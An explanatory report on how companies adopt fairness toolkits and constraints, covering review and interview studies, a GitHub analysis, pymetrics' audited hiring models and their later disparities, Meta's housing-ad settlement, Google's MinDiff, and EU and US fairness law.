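*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published up to August 2025, of people who develop AI in companies. The review's definition of "responsible AI" includes fairness, privacy, explanation, safety and documentation, so toolkits are only part of its subject.

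According to the review, studies before 2022 consistently found that practitioners knew little about libraries such as Fairlearn and AIF360. In studies since 2023, practitioners use these toolkits in their daily work and adapt them to their needs, often to audit products.

Use has probably grown, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. The reviewers cite five papers for the earlier pattern and five for the later one, but the two sets studied different kinds of people. One of the earlier papers recruited only people who had never used a fairness toolkit, so it can't show how common such people were. One of the later papers interviewed specialists in AI fairness. Comparing beginners with specialists would suggest growth even if nothing had changed. Vaast's work, which the review also covers, avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The interviews showed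 a shift toward treating AI ethics as important, but that is evidence about attitudes rather than toolkit use.

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack the expertise for this work, and more than 120 report that companies give it low priority. Over 100 report that the available tools and guidelines are too abstract for everyday development. These figures count papers, and a paper can report a problem that only a few of its participants raised, so the figures don't measure the share of developers who face it.

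The lack of expertise extends beyond fairness. A 2023 study found that practitioners often lacked a basic understanding of differential privacy. Audit features can also mislead their users. In a 2020 study, data scientists trusted charts from interpretability tools that they didn't fully understand, and used them to explain away suspicious model behaviour.

Most of the evidence consists of what practitioners told researchers. Interviews were used in 106 of the papers, with an average of 27 participants, and surveys were used in 28 papers. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can help explain why someone avoids a tool, but they are a poor way to estimate how many people use it. To learn whether a toolkit makes models fairer, researchers could give it to some teams and not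 others, then compare the finished models.

The nine reviewers include Hanna Wallach, who co-wrote the paper behind Fairlearn's reductions method, and Andrew Selbst, a critic of these tools who led the paper on the five traps. All nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. Their sources are heavily Western, and only nine papers include participants from Asia.

### What public code shows

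Code shows what developers did rather than what they remember or choose to report. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* reports a March 2025 search of GitHub, a code-sharing site, for projects using any of 13 fairness libraries. The search produced 1,885 candidates, but some named a library only in a comment, imported it without using it, or used an unrelated package with the same name. After filtering, 204 projects, about 11%, remained.

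About 71% of the 204 were for learning or exploration, such as tutorials on reducing bias. The other 60 addressed real problems, including credit approval, police use of force and keeping patients in HIV care.

The researchers excluded real-world projects with a single contributor, which they treated as private, but kept learning projects with a single contributor, which raised the share of learning projects. Searching only ordinary Python files lowered that share, because it left out notebooks, which mix code with explanation and are the usual format for tutorials.

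A project that addresses a real problem may not be in use. One credit-scoring project trains the prejudice remover at eight strengths and also tries two post-processing methods, which looks more like a comparison of methods than a lender's working system.

The 60 projects used fairness libraries, but most did not measure fairness directly. About 83% used general-purpose functions, such as counts of false positives, and 17% directly used a measure of group fairness. None used a measure of fairness to individuals or subgroups. A developer can build a fairness measure by comparing false positives between groups, but some of the general-purpose functions have nothing to do with fairness, such as one that converts a dataset of comments into another format.

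The paper reports, as percentages, how often projects that tried to reduce bias changed the training, the data or the outputs. It doesn't state the total behind these percentages, but they fit 29 uses of these methods. Its breakdown of the same projects by purpose fits 22 projects, so some must have used more than one method. Another table gives larger counts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

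| What the developer changed | Reported share | Uses out of 29 | Count in the other table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 44.8% | 13 | 25 |
| Data | 37.9% | 11 | 16 |
| Outputs | 17.2% | 5 | 8 |

Training comes first in both counts, but it leads by only two uses in the smaller one. If the 29 were a random sample, the true share for training could be anywhere from under 30% to over 60%. The study therefore doesn't establish that developers prefer constrained training.

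Public code leaves out most of the places where a fairness constraint would matter, because banks, hospitals and large technology companies usually keep their code private. Some have also built their own tools. Public code also doesn't show whether anyone deployed the model, or whether a measured gap changed a decision. GitHub's search covers only recently active projects, so it can miss finished ones. The number of projects using fairness libraries has risen, but the researchers point out that machine learning as a whole has grown too, so the proportion may not have changed.

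### First attempts with a toolkit

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 practitioners use these libraries for the first time. All had encountered fairness problems at work. Each built a model to decide which pupils in Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring, using about 650 records. In an hour-long interview, they explored Fairlearn and AIF360, then applied one of them to their model while thinking aloud.

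Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. Seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features, and none of those seven considered whether other features might reveal the same information. Hardt and colleagues had warned about this mistake six years earlier.

The toolkits also influenced how participants defined the problem. Of the seven who had planned to predict a number, such as a pupil's grade, five switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. Predicting only whether a pupil will pass treats someone who narrowly fails like someone who fails badly, though the second pupil may need more help. Only two of the 11 participants raised concerns about choosing what to predict based on what the toolkits supported.

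Most participants copied the toolkit's examples when they wrote code. The time limit may have encouraged this, but 14 of 24 respondents to an accompanying survey said they would also look for the fastest available solution at work. Only 21 of the 71 people who started the survey finished it, so its figures come from a small group who were probably more interested in fairness than most.

The interviews are good evidence of the mistakes beginners make, but they provide little evidence about experienced users. They also cover older software. Several participants particularly liked a Fairlearn dashboard that its developers had stopped working on by the time the paper appeared.

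A 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues raised the concern that toolkits encourage a "checkbox culture". According to the 2026 review, which Balayn co-wrote, many practitioners in that study ran every measure a toolkit offered without understanding what each one meant. They then used the measures they had picked to argue that their model was fair.

The lender's original rule shows how much the choice matters:

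| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share approved | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Share approved among people who would repay | 94% | 78% | 16 points |
| Share who repay among people approved | 79% | 72% | 7 points |
| Share of decisions that are correct | 79% | 76% | 3 points |

A developer who ran all four measures and reported only the last could present the rule as nearly fair. A fifth measure, calibration, would show no gap, because the lender's score is perfectly calibrated.

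### Practitioners in 23 countries

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) is based on interviews with 26 people whose AI projects spanned 23 countries. The recruitment messages asked for experience with AI and didn't mention fairness, so the sample is less likely to overrepresent people with a special interest in fairness, though all of them volunteered.

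Eleven of the 26 participants used no technique to promote fairness beyond looking at the data. Seven worked on the data, for example by balancing the number of records from different groups. Boufaied and colleagues classify only two participants' techniques as "model-oriented", and neither clearly changed how a model learned. One participant analysed the Pareto frontier between fairness and accuracy, and their team also adjusted decision thresholds, which is post-processing. The other used LIME and SHAP, two tools that estimate how much each feature contributed to a model's output. The published interviews therefore contain no clear case of training with a fairness constraint.

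Only two or three of the 26 participants used explicit fairness measures (the paper's tables give different counts). Eleven relied on ordinary performance measures, and one participant said that a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. A model can exceed 80% accuracy while making nearly all its mistakes about one group.

When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 participants left it out of the decision. Six treated it as negotiable, and four put it first. One participant who put features first called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake".

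Some of this neglect may be reasonable, because participants worked on subjects such as wireless communication, remote sensing and agriculture, where there may be no groups of people to compare. The interviewers also explained fairness to participants who were unfamiliar with it, which may have influenced their later answers. The sample includes several AI researchers and a professor, and 26 people can't represent 23 countries. Even so, the results suggest that practitioners outside specialist fairness teams rarely use the methods researchers have developed.

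### Measuring without reducing, and the reverse

Developers can measure unfairness without trying to reduce it. Only about 22 of the 60 real-world GitHub projects used a method for reducing bias, and six of the 13 libraries don't offer one. The review also found that companies often use toolkits for auditing. Measurement is probably easier to introduce, because it needs only a model's decisions and some information about groups. Reducing a gap between groups means changing a product, and someone has to accept any loss of accuracy.

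Boufaied and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their interviews, with seven people working on the data but at most three using explicit fairness measures. Developers often balance data to improve accuracy, so they can do it without a fairness library or a definition of fairness.

Practitioners may wrongly assume that a tool worked. Reweighing the lender's data left the 30-point gap in its approval rates unchanged, and the lender would not have noticed without comparing the rates afterwards.

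### Missing information about groups

The most basic obstacle is that many developers don't know which group each person belongs to. A lender that has never recorded ethnicity can't calculate its approval rates by ethnicity, let alone constrain them. In finance, rules restrict how companies collect and use demographic data. One of the 11 participants in the 2022 study by Deng and colleagues noted that Swedish datasets don't usually include race.

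Sometimes a firm that supplies a model wants to test it for bias, but the data about the people affected belongs to the business that built an application on the model. Toolkits that estimate group membership can help, but a developer needs at least some records of people whose group is known to check the estimates.

### Choosing a measure

A developer who has the data must still choose what to measure. Interview studies from 2021 to 2025 repeatedly found that people who wanted to use toolkits did not understand how the main fairness measures differ. AIF360 offers more than 71 measures, a range that is useful to a specialist but makes choosing harder for a beginner.

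The libraries' discussion pages show the same difficulty. The GitHub study used software to sort 4,212 posts from these pages into topics. About 33% concerned datasets and 20% asked for opinions, often about which fairness problems to look for or which measure suited a situation. The researchers named each topic after reading its most common words and ten sample posts, so these figures are approximate. More than half of the posts came from Fairlearn's page, and some of those were discussions among Fairlearn's developers.

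More training would help, and many of the reviewed papers recommend it, but the choice also involves non-technical questions. Participants in the 2022 study wanted to consult education and legal experts before deciding. In the survey, 21 of 27 respondents said they would involve legal and regulatory experts in a fairness problem, and 20 said they would involve experts in the business.

### Fitting the software into existing work

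People reported installation problems on the discussion pages of nine libraries. These pages probably understate how many users such problems deter, because someone who gives up on installing a library may never post about it.

Ten of the 11 participants in the 2022 study said they could adopt a toolkit only if it fit easily into their existing work. Eight noticed that Fairlearn's commands resemble those of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library they already used, and thought this would help. A toolkit's technical range may matter less to such users than whether it works with their own code.

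Fairness toolkits are also harder to use with some types of model. One survey respondent found AIF360 hard to apply because many of their models did not make yes-or-no predictions. Practitioners who build recommendation systems or chatbots report similar problems, since most fairness libraries were designed for classification. Toolkits concentrate on a model's outputs and offer less help with earlier work, such as labelling data or deciding what to predict.

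Some researchers now design tools together with the people who will use them. Nineteen of the 161 reviewed papers propose something for a particular application, field or stage of development. One team worked with ten practitioners on Farsight, which helps developers identify possible harms while prototyping a language model application.

### Little reward for the work

Many companies give practitioners little reason to use these tools, and easier software would not change that. Fairness work often has to fit within deadlines and budgets that product teams set. Managers may resist if it costs money or delays a launch, and start-ups have even less time and staff to spare. In the 2022 survey, five of 31 respondents said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, 15 said it had none, and 11 were unsure.

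A toolkit can become a formality when practitioners lack the time to investigate further. Practitioners in several studies worried that this had happened to their evaluations. People who do more than their job requires report stress and burnout, and some of their colleagues choose other work.

At some companies, however, good documentation of model testing now counts toward a practitioner's performance targets. Teams also gain support when customers ask for explanations of a model's decisions, or when managers expect regulation. Many practitioners appeal to profit and reputation, but Deng and colleagues report in their review that this can backfire, because companies may then adopt fairness tools for publicity or only where it suits their business.

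It is hard to judge from interviews which of these obstacles matter most. A developer might blame a lack of time when the real difficulty is choosing a measure, or blame the software when nobody has asked for a fair model. Researchers could run an experiment that gives some teams training and others protected time, then compare what they do.

### Why the studies disagree

The review describes growing adoption, while Boufaied and colleagues found very little use of formal methods a few months after the review's search ended. Differences in sampling explain much of the discrepancy. Some of the review's recent studies focused on people who already worked on fairness, whereas Boufaied and colleagues recruited people for their experience with AI in general. A large company could have a specialist team that uses Fairlearn regularly and hundreds of developers who have never used it.

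The studies also define use differently. By the review's definition, a team that runs a fairness measure before a launch has adopted a toolkit, even if it never changes a model. Boufaied and colleagues asked separately about techniques, measures and priorities, which made superficial use of tools easier to see.

The studies also differ on which methods are most common. Most often, the GitHub projects changed the training, while the interviewees changed their data. The GitHub study could find only projects that call a fairness library, so it would miss much of the work the interviewees described, since developers can balance data without one. Constrained training is harder to write from scratch, so developers who use it are more likely to appear in a search for these libraries.

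This evidence has little bearing on training language models on written principles. Most of the reviewed studies concern predictive models, and the reviewers say it is unclear whether their findings apply to generative AI. They call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where faster development and higher stakes may create different pressures.

Outside those companies, practitioners report that fairness is even harder to define for a chatbot, which can produce almost any text and affect groups that nobody has identified. One practitioner whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed tested a chatbot with the same query about Christians and about Muslims, and considered it fair if the results were equal. This is a reasonable first check, but it covers only the queries and groups the tester thought to include.

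## Where the tools run in production and what the law asks

Interviews and public code show how developers work, but only records from a live system can show whether constraining a model improves how people are treated, and companies seldom share those records. Pymetrics, a firm that screened job applicants for employers, is one well-documented exception. It let outsiders inspect its software in 2020 and later gave researchers the results of more than four million applications.

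### A hiring model tested before release

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh et al., 2021) describes how pymetrics built a hiring model. An employer chose some of its best staff in a role, usually 50 to 100 people, to play 12 online games based on psychological studies. pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish their style of play from that of other people in its database. Applicants then played the same games, and the classifier recommended those who played most like the chosen staff. If most of those staff came from one group, the classifier could learn to prefer that group's style of play.

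The moral constraint was the four-fifths rule, which required every group's pass rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. pymetrics searched for a combination of game features that gave an accurate and fair model, rather than adding this requirement to the loss. It tested fairness on a reference group of past players who had reported their sex and ethnicity. If no model met the standards for both accuracy and fairness, pymetrics released none.

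Like a Seldonian algorithm, this procedure can end without returning a model. But it adds no safety margin for chance variation, and it uses the same reference group to guide the search and to test the final model. The reference group typically had over 10,000 people, which limits the error from both. With 2,000 people from each ethnic group and a pass rate of about half, chance would typically shift a ratio near 0.8 by about 0.03.

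A team from Northeastern University audited pymetrics' software in the summer of 2020. They read the source code, studied the records of seven client projects and ran tests on data from one of them. They confirmed that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and that the classifier did not receive anyone's sex or ethnicity. They also fed it manipulated staff data, as a dishonest employer might, and could not get a biased model past the checks. The software would not have stopped a pymetrics employee from releasing an untested model, but the company required a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

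pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and four of its employees are co-authors of the paper. The auditors received the money before they delivered their findings, and they kept the final say over what they published. A more serious limitation is the scope that the two sides agreed in advance. It left out combined groups such as Black women, the question of whether the games predict job performance, and pymetrics' yearly checks on models already in use. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, propose a broader kind of audit that examines the assumptions behind a hiring tool.

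### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied what the models did after release. Their data covers 3.4 million people who applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. pymetrics supplied the data and could not veto the research.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. That is above the threshold in the four-fifths rule, but US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and combined rates can hide large gaps. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The model for one job recommends 60 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black applicants, and the model for the other does the reverse. The overall rates are equal, although each model has a ratio of 0.67.

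Bommasani and colleagues tested each position that had enough data. In 10.6% of them, the models recommended Black applicants at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group, and the gap was too large to be explained by chance. These positions attracted 26% of all applications from Black people. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications to these positions would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed the same test.

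These results don't contradict the audit, which covered only tests before release. The auditors had warned that the reference group might not resemble a particular job's applicants. Employers could also choose their own cutoffs, whereas the later study counted any score below 0.5 as a rejection. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics had developed each model, so they can't tell which of these explanations matters most. They also know the race of only about 40% of applicants, and think they have probably underestimated the problem.

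The study also found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than would happen if the decisions were independent. A limit on group rates would not prevent this harm. pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, and some employers shared the same model. In a simulation, applicants had to try 25 models to bring the chance of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

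### Housing advertisements under a court settlement

pymetrics chose its own constraint, but Meta adopted one to settle a lawsuit. In 2022 the US government accused the company of using a discriminatory algorithm to decide which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* gives the terms of the settlement. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time, and stopped offering housing advertisers any targeting options related to protected characteristics. It also built the Variance Reduction System to change who sees the advertisements.

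The system's targets concern the difference in makeup between the audience eligible to see an advertisement and the audience that sees it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but 40% of the actual one, the gap is 10 percentage points. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the targets cover sex and estimated race or ethnicity. This measure is close to demographic parity, applied to advertisements instead of loans. The targets apply to results, not to how Meta trains its models.

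Meta and the government agreed on the targets in January 2023, and Guidehouse, an outside reviewer, issued its first compliance report that June. The Justice Department said that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. Inman's *Facebook announces new system to avoid housing ad discrimination* (2023) reported that Meta also planned to extend the system to job and credit advertisements. These checks rely on estimates of race, and errors in the estimates can hide a real gap or create a false one.

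### Google's MinDiff

Google released MinDiff in 2020 as part of a planned library of fairness methods. TensorFlow's *Applying MinDiff to Improve Model Fairness* (2020) demonstrates it on a classifier that flags toxic comments. The developer picks two slices of the data, and MinDiff adds a penalty to the loss for differences between the model's scores on the two. If one slice contains harmless comments that mention a certain religion and the other contains harmless comments that don't, the penalty pushes their false positive rates closer together.

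One version of the penalty uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are scores from one slice, and b and b′ are from the other. The function k is close to 1 when two scores are similar and close to 0 when they are very different. When both slices have the same distribution of scores, the three averages are equal and the penalty is zero. VentureBeat's *Google's MinDiff aims to mitigate unfair biases in classifiers* (2020) reports Google's view that this version removes bias and preserves accuracy better than one that only reduces the correlation between predictions and groups.

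TensorFlow's *MinDiff overview* warns that the method's penalty may reduce performance on the original task, and leaves product owners to decide how to balance fairness against performance. Anyone can use MinDiff, but its availability in a public library is weak evidence of deployment and doesn't show how much it has narrowed the gaps between groups in any of Google's own products.

### Chatbots and written principles

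Language models trained on written principles reach far more people than any fairness library. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own principles and can change them. Outsiders can test the finished models against these principles but can't inspect the training. The outsiders who audited pymetrics could read its code, but the public could not test its models.

Microsoft is preparing a similar document and published a draft, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, in September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that it was a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft is 37 pages long and should guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

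According to Revell, the draft is meant to ensure that people keep meaningful control over the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Publishing it early lets critics object before Microsoft trains a model on it. But because Microsoft wrote it for future models, there is no evidence yet that training on it works.

| System | Who wanted the constraint | What outsiders could check |
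|---|---|---|
| pymetrics' hiring models | The company, to comply with hiring law | Code and selected projects, then recommendations to real applicants |
| Meta's housing advertisements | The US government | Results, measured against agreed targets |
| Google's MinDiff | Google | The method's code |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | The developers | The models' behaviour, but not their training |
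| Microsoft's draft code | Microsoft | The text |

Meta's case was the only one in which someone outside the company had the power to insist on a result. Results matter because code can pass an audit while some of the models fail in use, as happened at pymetrics.

### The European Union's duty to correct bias

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include tools that filter job applications. Providers must establish practices to detect, prevent and correct biases that could endanger health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to hiring tools and other listed uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

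The duty gives providers a reason to correct bias as well as measure it, but not necessarily to change the training algorithm. It is part of the Act's quality criteria for training, validation and test data, so a provider might concentrate on the data. But a model trained on balanced data can still make biased decisions, so the provider would also need to check the finished model's decisions.

Most systems already on the market when the duty starts will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A major redesign to reduce bias would therefore bring an old model under these rules, and a company could avoid them by leaving the model unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

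### Permission to use sensitive data

To correct a gap between ethnic groups, a developer needs to know people's ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as specially protected information. The July regulation added Article 4a to the AI Act, which allows developers to use such data for finding and correcting bias where this is strictly necessary. They must meet six conditions:

- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively.
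- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- The developer's records explain why the data was necessary.

The earlier law gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to businesses that use those systems, and to the providers and users of other AI, but does not require them to look for bias. The change could help where a supplier builds the model but its customer holds the information about the people affected. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to limit such use to what is strictly necessary and to safeguard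 it well. The final text includes both requirements.

The permission already applies, more than a year before the duty does. Its conditions probably suit constraints applied during training better than separate thresholds for each group. Training needs group labels only for past records, which the developer can then delete. Separate thresholds need every new applicant's group for as long as the system runs, and the permission probably doesn't cover that.

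The ban on access by other parties also makes outside audits harder, because an auditor may not be able to see the data that would reveal a gap. Cryptographic proofs of fairness might help.

### The US federal retreat

In US employment law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means using a seemingly neutral procedure that has much worse results for one group, even if nobody intended it.

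The rule against disparate impact gives employers a reason to change how they train a model. A gap in outcomes between groups can start an investigation, and the case may depend on whether another procedure would have met the same business need with less disparity. Equally accurate models can differ in fairness, so an employer that searches for the fairer ones is in a stronger legal position.

The rule against disparate treatment makes some remedies risky. Title VII forbids employers to use different cutoff scores for different races on employment tests, so separate thresholds like the lender's would be illegal in hiring. pymetrics avoided this problem by using data on race and sex only to test its models. It would have liked to examine combinations of the two, but the relevant agencies don't recognise such groups. According to Wilson and colleagues, choosing a less accurate model to meet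 a standard outside the regulations could have given someone grounds to sue.

A model trained with a fairness constraint falls between these cases. It applies one cutoff to everyone, but its developer used race in training it, so its legal position is less certain.

In 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which put the theory of disparate impact under scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the order's effect on employment policy was still unclear. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, but it can influence which cases federal agencies pursue. Employers now have less reason to fear a federal investigation over a gap between groups, but the order doesn't reduce their risk of a lawsuit over how they used race to close it.

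### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias and to publish a summary. The law sets no ratio that tools must meet, so employers can comply by measuring bias without changing the model. In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Frida Polli of pymetrics welcomed the law as a possible turning point for responsible regulation.

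Later research has found that the law has limited effect, largely because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. An auditor may not settle whether the law applies either. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* makes no judgement on this for the system it covers, and notes that algorithm audits still lack generally accepted standards.

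The city's guidance also lets a supplier provide data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge all of it. Merging pymetrics' records this way would give Black applicants a ratio of 0.90 and hide every position that failed. Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing each position separately.

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* argues that audits won't produce accountability on their own and proposes specific standards enforced by regulators. Access to data is also a problem. pymetrics volunteered its data, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their critical findings may discourage other companies from doing the same. They suggest that legislators consider requiring hiring firms to give researchers access, as the EU already does for very large online platforms.
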